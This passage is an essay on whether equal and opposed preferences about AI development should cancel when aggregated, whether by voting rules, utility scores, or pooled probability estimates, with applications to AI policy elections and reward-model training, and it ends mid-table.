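# Should Opposed Value Commitments Cancel Out When Preferences Are Aggregated for AI?

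## What is being combined, and what cancelling means

Preference aggregation turns many people's views into one decision. An election does this with ballots, and a committee does it with a show of hands. Aggregation is hard when people disagree, and the simplest hard case is two groups of equal size that want opposite things. Suppose half of a country wants artificial intelligence (AI) developed faster and the other half wants it slowed, so that every person on one side has a counterpart on the other. Should the decision be the same as if neither side had expressed a view?

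Opposed value commitments should sometimes cancel out, as +1 and −1 add up to 0. But it is not obvious what these numbers should measure (the number of people, strength of feeling, money, or evidence about some fact), so people who agree that two sides "cancel" may be agreeing to quite different things.

### Where the question comes up

One place is public policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and from investors in the company. Part of its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, started some months later to counter it and supports tighter regulation.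 The two networks roughly match two camps in the wider public. The pro-acceleration camp wants AI development to go faster or with fewer limits, and the pro-caution camp wants it to go slower or with more limits. The match is rough because Leading the Future also argues for national standards and safeguards.

The other place is the training of AI models. Developers show raters two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function (a reward model) to the judgments. They then train the model to produce answers that score well. Some raters want a model to help freely with a risky request, and others want it to refuse. Fitting one scoring function to their judgments is a kind of voting rule, even if the developer never thought of it as one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point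 out that this is already a way of aggregating the raters' preferences, and in their view an opaque or flawed one.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides social choice into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers have to make all three at the outset, because even a vote on who may vote needs an electorate. Cancelling is part of aggregation, but it also depends on measurement, since two people who look like exact opposites on a ballot may look much less opposed in an interview.

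### A hundred voters and three policies

In a small example, a hundred voters must choose among three AI policies. Under *fast*, the government adds no new limits on AI. Under *conditional*, development proceeds if developers meet safety conditions. Under *pause*, development stops for now.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | fast | conditional | pause |
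| 45 | pause | conditional | fast |
| 10 | conditional | fast | pause |

The 45 voters in the top row are the pro-acceleration camp, and the 45 in the middle row are the pro-caution camp. The remaining ten belong to neither camp, but they would prefer *fast* if *conditional* were not an option.

The equal camps are an assumption, and American opinion is far from evenly split. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Cancelling those answers one for one leaves 56 percentage points of "too quickly". Political spending was much closer to even. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, "pro-innovation" committees had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections by late June, and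 "pro-safety" committees nearly $28 million. We assume exactly equal camps to isolate how a procedure handles the opposition itself, which is hard to see when one camp is bigger because most procedures then favour that camp for its size alone.

The middle policy is more realistic. Another September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to *conditional* than to either extreme.

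### Ballots, utilities and rules

Each row of the table is a **ranking**, a voter's list of the options from best to worst. The first two rows are **reversed ballots**, which list the same options in opposite order.

A ranking shows the order of someone's preferences but not their **intensity**, which is how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Suppose two members of the pro-acceleration camp score the policies from 0 to 10. One gives *fast* 10, *conditional* 9 and *pause* 0. The other gives them 10, 1 and 0. These scores are **utilities**, numbers for how good each option is in that person's view. The first voter considers *conditional* nearly as good as *fast*, and the second considers it nearly as bad as *pause*, but their ranked ballots are identical.

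People have long disputed whether intensities of preference can be compared between people. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025, *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*). If he was right, two camps can be equal only in size, but if such comparisons are meaningful, two camps of 45 might differ greatly in how strongly their members hold their preferences.

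An **aggregation rule** is a procedure that turns many people's rankings, ratings or votes into one ranking or choice. The output can be a full ranking for the group (a social welfare function, in the terminology of Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter) or just a winner (a social choice function). Different rules can produce different results from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. C comes first under the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot. A comes first under instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places. B comes first under ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head contests. The ballots alone therefore don't determine the group's view, and whether two of them cancel also depends on the rule.

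In a head-to-head contest, the **margin** of one option over another is the number of voters who rank it higher minus the number who rank it lower. If 60 out of 100 voters rank one policy above another and 40 do the reverse, the margin is 20.

Finally, the **default** is what happens if the rule picks nothing. For policy it is usually current law, and for a model it is how the model behaved before preference training. Treating opposed camps "as if neither had spoken" is neutral only if the default favours neither. If the example had no uncommitted voters and the other 90 cancelled, no votes would be left to count and the default would apply. If current law places no new limits on AI, the pro-acceleration camp would then get its first choice, even though the procedure was meant to ignore both camps.

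### Three claims in one word

Saying that two opposed groups cancel may mean that adding two voters with reversed ballots to an election does not change the outcome. Voting theorists call this requirement neutral reversal. According to Ding and colleagues, the idea is that each ballot makes its own contribution to how well or badly each option does, reversed ballots make opposite contributions, and a pair's contribution is the sum of the two, so the voters "balance each other out". Holliday and Pacuit (2020) observe in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that a reversed pair does not change the margin between any two options. Some well-known voting rules nevertheless violate neutral reversal.

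Applied to the hundred voters, the claim is that they should choose whatever the ten would have chosen on their own. Some people will find this sensible. Others will find it bizarre that ten voters settle the matter for a hundred, and they have some reason to. Ding and colleagues concede that one could take a more holistic view, on which a pair of reversed ballots, read together, favours the middle option over the two "polarizing" ones. On that view, the 90 as a group support *conditional*, because each half prefers it to what the other half wants.

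The remark may instead be about effort. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity to fight a bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity to support it. An onlooker tells them they are "just fighting a zero-sum battle" and would do better to send both sums to Oxfam, which they both like. Here, the donations' effects on the bill cancel. That is a causal claim, and it could be false, for instance if one charity spends its money more effectively than the other. The colleagues' convictions also remain as strong as before, and each would still rather see their own $1,000 go to the fight. Each donation still matters on its own, because if Christopher kept his money without telling Rebecca, hers would fund opposition to the bill with nothing from him to offset it.

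The New York congressional primary of June 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether opposing efforts have cancelled each other out. According to Rogelberg, pro-safety committees put $19 million behind Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who favoured AI regulation, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. (Sledge, working from federal records for the two networks, has a lower total of $21.3 million.) The winner was Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed and who promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. The two sides' spending may have cancelled out, but the result is just as consistent with AI money having had little effect in either direction, because the sums were far from equal, Lasher was the favourite anyway, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg. The spending also had purposes outside the district, so it could have had effects even if it did not change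 who won. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks that much of it was a signal to other politicians about what happens to those who take up AI regulation. Sledge suggests that the race pushed the industry out of the public eye, as only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

A much stronger, moral claim is that when two equal and opposite views cancel, nobody has to answer either of them. Neither of the other two claims establishes this. Suppose some of the pro-acceleration voters have a relative who may die waiting for a treatment that AI could speed up, and some of the pro-caution voters believe their children may die if AI goes wrong. Even if a rule produces the same policy it would have produced without these 90 people, the government may still owe them more explanation, or more protection against what they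 fear, than if they had never voted.

Arithmetic is a poor guide here because, as Baum points out, many people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade off against anything else. One person thinks heavy pollution is categorically wrong, and another thinks it is categorically wrong to stop people driving as they like. An AI system that tried to measure the strength of these views might find both to be infinite, in opposite directions, and infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero. A designer can get a definite answer by capping the strength of every view at some finite number, but Baum notes that the cap misrepresents the people who hold protected values.

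### Errors and values

Cancelling is plainly right in one setting, which probably gives the idea much of its appeal elsewhere. Suppose the voters are all trying to answer a question that has a correct answer. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, individual mistakes cancel out and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty, a result that Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, call the infallibility thesis.

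In this setting, two opposed votes should cancel because they are equally good evidence about the same fact. Suppose every voter is right with probability 0.6. A vote for "yes" then multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote for "no" divides them by 1.5, so one vote of each kind leaves the odds unchanged.

That reasoning applies only when there is a fact to estimate. If two people disagree about how much risk of disaster a faster cure for cancer is worth, there may be no true figure that one overestimates and the other underestimates. Averaging their answers gives a number in between, but no reason to think it is more accurate than either answer. Baum makes a related point about the "wisdom of the crowd": claiming that a crowd's ethical views are better than one person's requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. Yet Conitzer and colleagues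 note that the usual methods of training models assume a single true reward function, which human preferences reflect "up to noise". On that assumption, a rater who disagrees with the others about values looks the same as one who misread the question.

The dispute over AI involves both kinds of disagreement. The two camps disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is within twenty years, which is a question of fact, though a hard one. How to weigh that chance against the benefits of going faster is at least partly a question of value. People who believe in moral truths can say that voters make errors about values too, but they would still need a reason to think voters are right more often than not. Even on the factual question, two camps of equal size do not necessarily cancel out. If the 45 members of one camp all took their view from the same two newspapers, and the 45 in the other each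 worked theirs out independently, the second camp's votes are much stronger evidence.

### The questions that follow

Whether the 90 opposed voters should cancel is therefore several questions. Voting rules treat reversed ballots differently, and there are arguments for each treatment. It is also doubtful that *fast* and *pause* are true opposites, because people's reasons for supporting them vary so much. Even if they are, and the two sides have equal claims, the side that gives way may still be owed something. Preferences also differ in strength, which quadratic voting tries to measure by making voters give something up to cast more votes. In bargaining, camps that have other things to trade may do better than a standoff, though literally opposed values would cancel there too. A single decision-maker who is unsure which moral theory is true can face the same conflict. Some people think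 one direction deserves extra weight, for example because its mistakes are harder to reverse. Developers who train models on divided raters cannot wait for these questions to be settled, because the training procedure will handle the disagreement in some way whether or not they have chosen how.

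## Voting rules that cancel opposed ballots and rules that do not

When there are only two options, equal numbers of opposed votes must cancel under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. The first property, **anonymity**, means that two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. The second, **neutrality**, means that if everyone swaps the two options on their ballots, the result swaps too. Suppose 45 people vote for *fast* and 45 for *pause*, and a rule with both properties picks *fast*. If all 90 voters then change sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick *pause*. But the count is still 45–45, so anonymity requires it to pick *fast* again. It cannot do both, so it must declare a tie.

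Kenneth May's 1952 theorem adds a third condition, positive responsiveness, to anonymity and neutrality. Under this condition, if an option is tied or ahead and one more voter switches to it, it wins outright. For two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Anonymity and neutrality produce the tie at 45–45, and under positive responsiveness a single vote can break it.

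In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit reach majority rule by another route, in which cancelling does more of the work. They find positive responsiveness much too strong for elections with more than two options, and replace it with three conditions:

- Monotonicity: a winning option still wins if some voter moves it up.
- Pareto: an option that everyone prefers to another defeats it.
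- Neutral reversal, which they take from the mathematician Donald Saari: adding a reversed pair changes nothing.

The first half of their proof shows that an option can win only with a majority. Suppose *fast* won even though 55 people preferred *pause* and 45 preferred *fast*. If ten *pause* voters switched to *fast*, it would still win by monotonicity, now with 55 votes to 45. But apart from who cast which ballot, these are the original ballots with the two policies swapped, so by anonymity and neutrality *pause* should win. This contradiction shows that *fast* could not have won with 45 votes.

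The second half shows that a majority is enough. In the running example, 55 of the hundred voters prefer *fast* and 45 prefer *pause*. If we remove voters in pairs, one from each side, until no *pause* voters are left, the ten remaining voters all prefer *fast*, so *fast* wins by Pareto. If we then add the pairs back one at a time, *fast* still wins after each addition by neutral reversal, so it wins with all hundred voters.

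This last step would fail without neutral reversal. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* points out that a two-thirds rule, under which two options tie unless two thirds of the voters prefer one of them, also satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. Under that rule the ten voters would get *fast* on their own, and they would still get it if ten opposed pairs were added, since 20 votes out of 30 is exactly two thirds. An eleventh pair would produce a tie. Anyone who wants to require a supermajority for AI policy must therefore deny that opposed votes cancel.

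### The hundred voters under five rules

When there is a third option, well-known voting rules differ on whether opposed ballots cancel. The table shows the results under five of these rules, first with all hundred voters and then without the 45 opposed pairs, which leaves only the ten uncommitted voters.

| Rule | All 100 voters | The ten alone |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | *conditional* 110, *fast* 100, *pause* 90 | *conditional* 20, *fast* 10, *pause* 0 |
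| Pairwise majority | *conditional* beats each rival 55–45 | *conditional* beats each rival 10–0 |
| Plurality | *fast* and *pause* tie on 45; *conditional* has 10 | *conditional* wins with 10 |
| Instant runoff | *conditional* drops out; *fast* beats *pause* 55–45 | *conditional* wins |
| Unanimity | no policy defeats another, so the default stands | *conditional* wins |

The Borda count here gives a policy two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. A reversed pair therefore gives every policy two points. The 45 pairs add 90 points to each policy's total, so the other ten voters decide the order. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a formula that explains why this works for any number of options. Ranking options by Borda points is the same as ranking them by the sum of their margins over all the others, and a reversed pair does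 not change any margin. In the example, *conditional* leads both *fast* and *pause* by 10, and *fast* leads *pause* by 10. The sums are 20 for *conditional*, 0 for *fast* and −20 for *pause*.

Plurality counts only first places, so a reversed pair adds a vote to each extreme and none to the middle. Instant runoff has the same problem because it drops the option with the fewest first places. If nine or fewer opposed pairs join the ten voters, *conditional* wins under both rules. With exactly ten pairs, all three policies tie on first places. With eleven, *fast* and *pause* tie under plurality, while instant runoff drops *conditional* and elects *fast*. The number of opposed pairs therefore determines whether these rules choose the compromise or an extreme.

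Compromise candidates have lost real elections this way. One of Holliday and Pacuit's examples is the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. The ranked ballots showed that majorities preferred the Democrat, Andy Montroll, to each of the other candidates, but instant runoff elected the Progressive, Bob Kiss.

*Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) gives a smaller example that closely resembles the running one. Fifteen people are choosing a drink. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer; five rank beer, wine, milk; and four rank wine, beer, milk. Milk wins under plurality, beer wins a runoff between the two leaders, and wine beats each of the others head to head. The first two groups contain five reversed pairs. If those ten people leave, wine wins under all three methods, so the opposed pairs caused all the disagreement among the methods about the winner.

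Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, shows this more generally by splitting any set of ballots over three options into parts, each of which affects only certain kinds of rule. The part built from opposed rankings has no effect on head-to-head contests, but it causes every difference among positional rules, which award fixed points for each place on a ballot. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* points and a third place nothing. A reversed pair then gives each extreme 1 point and the middle option 2*s*. These totals are equal, so the pair cancels, only if *s* is ½, which is the Borda count with its points halved. Under plurality, *s* is 0. For the hundred voters, *conditional* wins whenever *s* is above 7/16, and below that *fast* wins or ties.

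The unanimity rule is the most easily disrupted of the five by opposed ballots. One policy defeats another only if every voter prefers it, so a single opposed pair can block the ten voters who agree on everything. Holliday and Pacuit allow that unanimity might suit a small club where people often agree, but it is of little help in choosing an AI policy for a divided country.

### Whether a reversed pair supports the middle option

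None of this proves that a rule ought to satisfy neutral reversal. Plurality's way of violating it is hard to defend, because the 90 opposed voters put *conditional* in last place by ranking it second. But a rule could also violate it in the opposite direction, and some people would not consider that a mistake.

Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, accepts that neutral reversal captures something important about neutrality, but mentions a doubt, which Ding and colleagues also concede, that a pair of reversed ballots may favour the middle option. Risse's reason is that the pair shows that each extreme has a voter who finds it rather bad, and removing both ballots discards that information. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government lists a related "compromise principle" in a primer on ranked voting, that a happy medium in politics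 is better than either of two warring extremes.

A positional rule can act on this thought by making second place worth more than half a point, so that every reversed pair adds more to the middle option than to either extreme. If second place is worth a full point, the same as first place, each person in effect votes against their last choice. Suppose the ten uncommitted voters had joined the pro-acceleration camp, so that 55 people rank *fast* first and 45 rank *pause* first. Borda and pairwise majority would pick *fast*, but the vote-against rule would pick *conditional*, by 100 points to 55. It would still pick *conditional* if 99 people ranked *fast* first and only one ranked *pause* first.

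That seems absurd, but milder versions don't. With second place worth 0.6, *conditional* gets 60 points from these two camps however they split, so *fast* needs more than 60 first places to win. Many people would find it reasonable for a compromise to win unless one side has more than 60% support.

A rule of this kind cannot give equal weight to each preference on a ballot. Ding and colleagues make this precise with a condition they call preferential equality. If two voters both rank one option immediately above another, the result should be the same whichever voter swaps them. Plurality violates this in the running example. One of the ten uncommitted voters and one member of the pro-caution camp both rank *conditional* immediately above *fast*. If the first voter swaps the two policies, *fast* gains a first place and wins 46–45. If the second makes the same swap, the vote totals do not change,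 because *pause* is still at the top of that ballot. Under the Borda count, either swap moves one point from *conditional* to *fast*.

When every voter ranks every option without ties, the rules that satisfy both preferential equality and neutral reversal are exactly the ones whose results depend only on margins, as Ding and colleagues prove. They also show that a weaker condition can take the place of neutral reversal: adding one copy of every possible ranking should leave the result unchanged. (The proof then also needs a mild assumption, roughly that cloning every voter changes nothing.)

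With three options, the six possible rankings form three reversed pairs, each with a different option in the middle. Even if each pair favours its middle option, the three effects balance, so a supporter of compromise has no reason to object to the weaker condition. But by the second result, anyone who accepts both that condition and preferential equality must also accept neutral reversal. The supporter of compromise therefore has to reject preferential equality and hold that a step from last place to second counts for more than a step from second to first.

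That may well be true of some voters. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment can be justified if the aim is to maximise total utility and the designer knows that one gap is systematically larger than the other. But this is a claim about how strongly people feel, and a ranking contains no evidence for it. If rankings are the only evidence available, the case for cancelling a reversed pair is good.

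### From pairs to larger groups

Groups of voters other than opposed pairs can also seem to balance out. In 1974 Young characterised the Borda count with four axioms, which Goto and Nakada restate. The first is neutrality. Faithfulness requires the result to match a lone voter's ranking. Consistency requires that if two separate electorates each place one option at least as high as another, the combined electorate does too, and that it places the option strictly higher if either of them does. The fourth axiom, **cancellation**, requires all the options to tie if the margin between every two options is zero.

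Cancellation covers more cases than reversed pairs do. Suppose four voters rank four options as follows: A, B, C, D; then B, A, D, C; then C, D, B, A; then D, C, A, B. No two of these ballots are reversed. Yet every head-to-head contest is 2–2, so Young's axiom demands a complete tie. (With only three options the difference disappears, because any set of ballots whose margins are all zero consists of reversed pairs.)

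Cancellation and consistency together imply neutral reversal. A reversed pair of ballots has a zero margin between every two options, so the pair alone produces a complete tie by cancellation. Consistency then implies that adding the pair to another electorate does not change the outcome.

Consistency also has a consequence that is much easier to dispute. Suppose one voter ranks *fast*, *conditional*, *pause*, another ranks *conditional*, *pause*, *fast*, and a third ranks *pause*, *fast*, *conditional*. Each policy comes first once, second once and third once. The policies hold symmetric positions in these rankings, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie. By consistency, adding these three voters to any election should never change its result. Yet each head-to-head contest between the policies has a winner, since two of the three voters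 prefer *fast* to *conditional*, two prefer *conditional* to *pause*, and two prefer *pause* to *fast*. This circular majority preference is known as Condorcet's paradox.

### Saari and Risse on rotating ballots

Saari and the philosopher Mathias Risse disagree mainly about whether such circles should cancel. Saari thinks the Borda count is uniquely justified, while Risse thinks several methods are reasonable. Risse quotes Saari's opening example, in which Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40. If each Bill supporter is paired with a Sally supporter and each pair counts as a tie, the five people left over show that the group wants Sally. This approach determines what a group wants by identifying which combinations of ballots are ties and setting them aside. Saari sets aside both reversed pairs and sets of ballots that rotate the same list so that each option occupies each place exactly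 once. Setting aside both kinds leads to the Borda count.

In a variant of the running example, adding rotating ballots changes the winner under pairwise majority but not under the Borda count. The variant omits the 45 reversed pairs, which don't affect the result under either rule. Suppose six of the ten uncommitted voters rank *conditional*, *fast*, *pause* and the other four rank *fast*, *conditional*, *pause*. *Conditional* wins under both rules. Then nine voters join, three for each of the rotating ballots above. The Borda count gives each policy nine more points, so *conditional* still wins, by 25 to 23 to 9. But six of the nine new voters prefer *fast* to *conditional*, which turns a 6–4 lead for *conditional* into a 10–9 lead for *fast*. *Fast* also beats *pause*, 13–6, so it now wins under pairwise majority.

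Saari ignores the nine newcomers because their ballots give no policy an advantage. Risse objects that this sounds like fairness to candidates, which has little to do with what the voters want. A better argument would be that removing the nine loses no information about how high each option stands in people's rankings, although it does lose information about how options compare head-to-head. Removing a reversed pair of ballots takes one vote from each side of every head-to-head contest, whereas removing a rotating set of three takes two votes from one side and one from the other.

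Which kind of information matters depends on the purpose of the vote. If the purpose is to score each option by its place on people's ballots, rotating sets are ties and the Borda count is right, but they are not ties if the purpose is to find the ranking that most head-to-head votes support, which is how Risse understands majority rule for several options. Saari's second requirement therefore assumes what a supporter of Condorcet denies. Saari's more recent defence of Borda tends to confirm this. Saari says there that the aim in an election with six candidates is to identify the group's favourite among all six, not merely within one pair. A Condorcet supporter could reply that the favourite is the candidate who beats each of the others.

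Saari has another argument, which does not depend on fairness to candidates. Three rotating ballots produce a 2–1 result in each head-to-head contest. The same results could come from two voters with reversed ballots and a third whose own preferences run in a circle. The first two would then cancel, and the group's preference would naturally be circular too. A tally of pairs cannot distinguish the two situations, so Saari argues that it treats three sensible voters as if one of them were irrational. Risse answers that a supporter of Condorcet may simply assume that voters have proper rankings, as a supporter of Borda must. The problem arises only for voters without rankings, and the Borda count isn't defined for them.

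Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, denies this. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of that candidate's votes over all the head-to-head contests, so it can also be calculated for voters with circular preferences, and those preferences cancel to a tie. Saari reports using this method with a co-author to analyse engineering decisions in which circular data do occur. Saari is right that Borda applies to such preferences, but this does not answer Risse's main objection, because adding up votes across all the contests is itself a choice about what the vote is for.

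One difference between the two kinds of cancelling seems to favour Risse. If *pause* is struck from a reversed pair of ballots, they are still reversed and still cancel, but rotating ballots stop cancelling when an option is removed. Goto and Nakada give an example in which twelve voters with rotating ballots tie three options under Borda, but split 8–4 between two of them when the third is removed. In the variant above, striking *pause* leaves *fast* ahead by 10–9, and the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two options. Borda therefore picks *conditional* when *pause* is available and *fast* when it isn't, even though *pause* comes last and nobody has changed their mind. Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, defends Borda by treating the number of options between two others on a ballot as a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one of them, so new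 options ought to alter the result. That again assumes information about strength of preference that a ranking doesn't strictly contain.

Condorcet's approach has drawbacks too. In the variant, ten voters choose *conditional*, nine are collectively tied, and the two groups together choose *fast*. Results of this kind are known as the reinforcement paradox. Brandt, Dong and Peters prove in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, with three candidates and at least eight voters, no rule can avoid the paradox if it always elects a candidate who beats all the others when there is one. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A characterization of Black's voting rule*, give axioms for a rule that combines the two approaches by electing such a candidate if there is one and the Borda winner if not.

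Little of this matters for the two AI camps, because Borda and Condorcet agree about reversed pairs, and rotating ballots can arise only if some people rank *conditional* last. Someone might rank it last because they think safety conditions would give false reassurance while development carried on much as before. But if everyone sees *conditional* as lying between the other two policies, and prefers policies closer to their favourite, nobody ranks it last and no rotating sets arise.

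### What the axioms leave open

The axioms are a strong reason to let the 45 pairs cancel if rankings are all anyone knows. They do not cover strength of preference, which rankings do not record.

The axioms also do not help decide which ballots should count. Holliday and Pacuit define a voting rule as one that gives a result for every possible set of rankings, and anonymity gives each ballot the same influence whatever the voter's reasons. Under a rule that cancels opposed ballots, a ballot cast out of spite therefore cancels an opposed one cast after a year of study. People who want to exclude certain preferences from a decision about AI need an argument from outside voting theory, as do people who want to include them.

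Someone must also choose the options. If the government offers the hundred voters only *fast* and *pause*, the opposed pairs cancel and *fast* wins 55–45. If it adds *conditional*, the pairs still cancel, but *conditional* wins. In both cases, the voting rule treats voters and options as the axioms require.

A neutral rule can't favour *fast* over *pause* in declaring a winner, but Holliday and Pacuit also leave open which policy applies by default after a tie. A unanimity rule is neutral in their sense because it treats the two policies identically on every set of ballots. But if the default is current law, and current law places no new limits on AI, 99 people who want a pause can't get one under that rule as long as one person prefers to go fast.

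## Whether acceleration and caution are true opposites

The argument for letting 45 pairs of reversed ballots cancel relied on the assumption that only the voters' rankings were known. A government could also ask voters how much they would mind getting *conditional* and what they expect to happen under each policy. The answers may show that two voters with reversed ballots are not true opposites.

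### How much each camp likes the middle policy

Suppose every member of both camps scores their favourite policy 1, their least favourite 0, and *conditional* some number *m* in between. The 90 voters give *fast* a total of 45, because half of them score it 1 and the other half 0. *Pause* also gets 45, and *conditional* gets 90*m*. If *m* is ½, the three totals are equal and the 90 voters cancel out, as they do under the Borda count. If *m* is 0.7, *conditional* gets 63, so the voters together favour the compromise. If *m* is 0.2, it gets 18, so together they favour either extreme over it.

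At *m* = ½ the two camps have **mirror-image utilities**, meaning their scores add up to the same constant for every option, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. This can hold even if the camps rate the compromise differently. If the pro-acceleration camp scores *conditional* 0.9 and the pro-caution camp scores it 0.1, the scores still add up to 1.

When opposing voters' utilities are not mirror images, cancelling their ballots can select a policy that doesn't have the highest total utility. Suppose the ten uncommitted voters give *conditional* 1, *fast* ½ and *pause* 0. If the opposing ballots cancel, *conditional* wins. But if *m* is 0.3, the totals for all hundred voters are 50 for *fast*, 45 for *pause* and 37 for *conditional*. Cancelling can also make *conditional* lose when it has the highest total. If the ten instead give *fast* 1, *conditional* ½ and *pause* 0,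 cancelling selects *fast*, but with *m* at 0.6 *conditional* has a total of 59 and *fast* has 55.

These totals assume that a point means the same in both camps, and Arrow would have denied that such comparisons mean anything. Part of the test doesn't need them. We can ask a member of the pro-acceleration camp what chance of *fast*, with *pause* as the alternative, would be as good as getting *conditional* for certain. Someone who scores *conditional* 0.7 will say 70%. We can then ask a member of the pro-caution camp what chance of *pause*, with *fast* as the alternative, would be as good. If the first says 70% and the second says 30%, the same lottery is as good as *conditional* for both of them, and they are opposites in everything except perhaps how much they have at stake. If both say 70%, both would prefer *conditional* to a coin toss between *fast* and *pause*, and if both say 20%,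 both would prefer the coin toss.

So when *m* is above ½, there is an argument for compromise that doesn't require adding up voters' scores. A tie between *fast* and *pause* has to be broken somehow, and all 90 voters prefer *conditional* to a coin toss between the two. The supporter of compromise couldn't have known this from rankings alone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described this difference in his 2020 essay *Convex and Concave Dispositions*. People with a concave disposition expect a mixture of two policies to be better than the average of the two, and people with a convex disposition expect it to be worse. Each group is right in some cases. If half an office wants the temperature at 18 degrees and the other half wants 26, then 22 will suit most people fairly well. But if half a country wants to drive on the left and the other half on the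 right, having everyone drive in the middle would be worse than choosing either side.

AI policy could be like either. Perhaps most of the benefits will come from products that no sensible safety condition would block, and most of the danger from a few very powerful systems. *Conditional* would then give each camp most of what it wants. But the conditions might be expensive enough to stop small developers and still too weak to catch a dangerous model. Both camps would then have reason to score *Conditional* close to 0. Much depends on the drafting, since "safety conditions" could mean anything from a reporting form to a licence that almost nobody can get.

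### Camps that want the same things

The two camps may also share all their values and disagree only about the facts. Suppose everyone thinks that, compared with going slower, acceleration is worth +1 if all goes well and −20 if it leads to a catastrophe. The −20 can allow for a catastrophe being irreversible. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of acceleration is (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*. Acceleration is therefore worth it if *p* is below 1/21, about 4.8%.

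One camp believes *p* is 1%, which makes acceleration worth 0.79. The other believes *p* is 20%, which makes acceleration worth −3.2. The camps vote in opposite directions, and if they are equal in size, the vote is tied. But either camp would change sides if it accepted the other's probability.

Exchanging estimates is a good way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts. Two people might both put the probability of catastrophe at 5% but score a catastrophe −10 and −100. Their break-even points are about 9% and 1%, so they vote in opposite directions, and exchanging estimates would change nothing. Better evidence might still bring them together, for instance if it showed that the risk was 0.1% or 40%. If the risk is between 1% and 9%, they will disagree however much they learn.

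When the disagreement is factual, a tied vote is a poor guide because ballots don't record the camps' probabilities. The simple average of their estimates, 1% and 20%, is 10.5%, more than twice the break-even point, so a government that used it would go slower. Adding the camps' expected values also favors going slower, since 0.79 − 3.2 is negative.

Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The pro-acceleration camp puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 99 and the pro-caution camp puts them at 1 to 4, so the combined odds are about 1 to 19.9. The break-even odds are 1 to 20, so by this method the two camps do cancel almost exactly, but only because of the numbers in the example. If the pro-caution camp had put the probability of catastrophe at 15%, this method would have favoured acceleration, while the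 simple average, now 8%, would still have favoured caution.

Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) gives a reason to prefer the second method. To behave like a single rational agent, a group must maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it learns something. Dietrich shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the only rules that achieve both combine people's values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a catastrophe will happen, combining beliefs geometrically means averaging log odds.

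Simple averaging gives different results depending on whether a government averages the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose some news is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The camps' probabilities rise to 4.8% and 55.6%, which average 30%. But if the government had already averaged the original estimates to get 10.5%, the same news would raise that figure to 37%. Averaging the log odds gives 20% in either order.

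The drawback of log odds is that they give very confident people a lot of influence over the result. If the pro-acceleration camp said 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would fall only to 10%, but the log-odds figure would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. A single person who says a catastrophe is impossible drives the log-odds figure to zero, unless somebody else is certain one will happen.

Both methods also give an answer between the camps' estimates, but the truth may lie outside that range. Philippe Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives an example. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each person separately whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Only someone who drew white will say odd, because the other person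 probably drew black. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is even. If 5% of the balls are white, each person gives "even" a 5% chance, and so does any average of the two, but the observer knows the total is even.

The AI camps may also have different evidence. If they started from the same probability and each then gained independent evidence, the right method is to combine that evidence, and the result depends on the starting probability.

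| How the estimates of 1% and 20% are combined | Probability of catastrophe | Value of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 10.5% | −1.2 |
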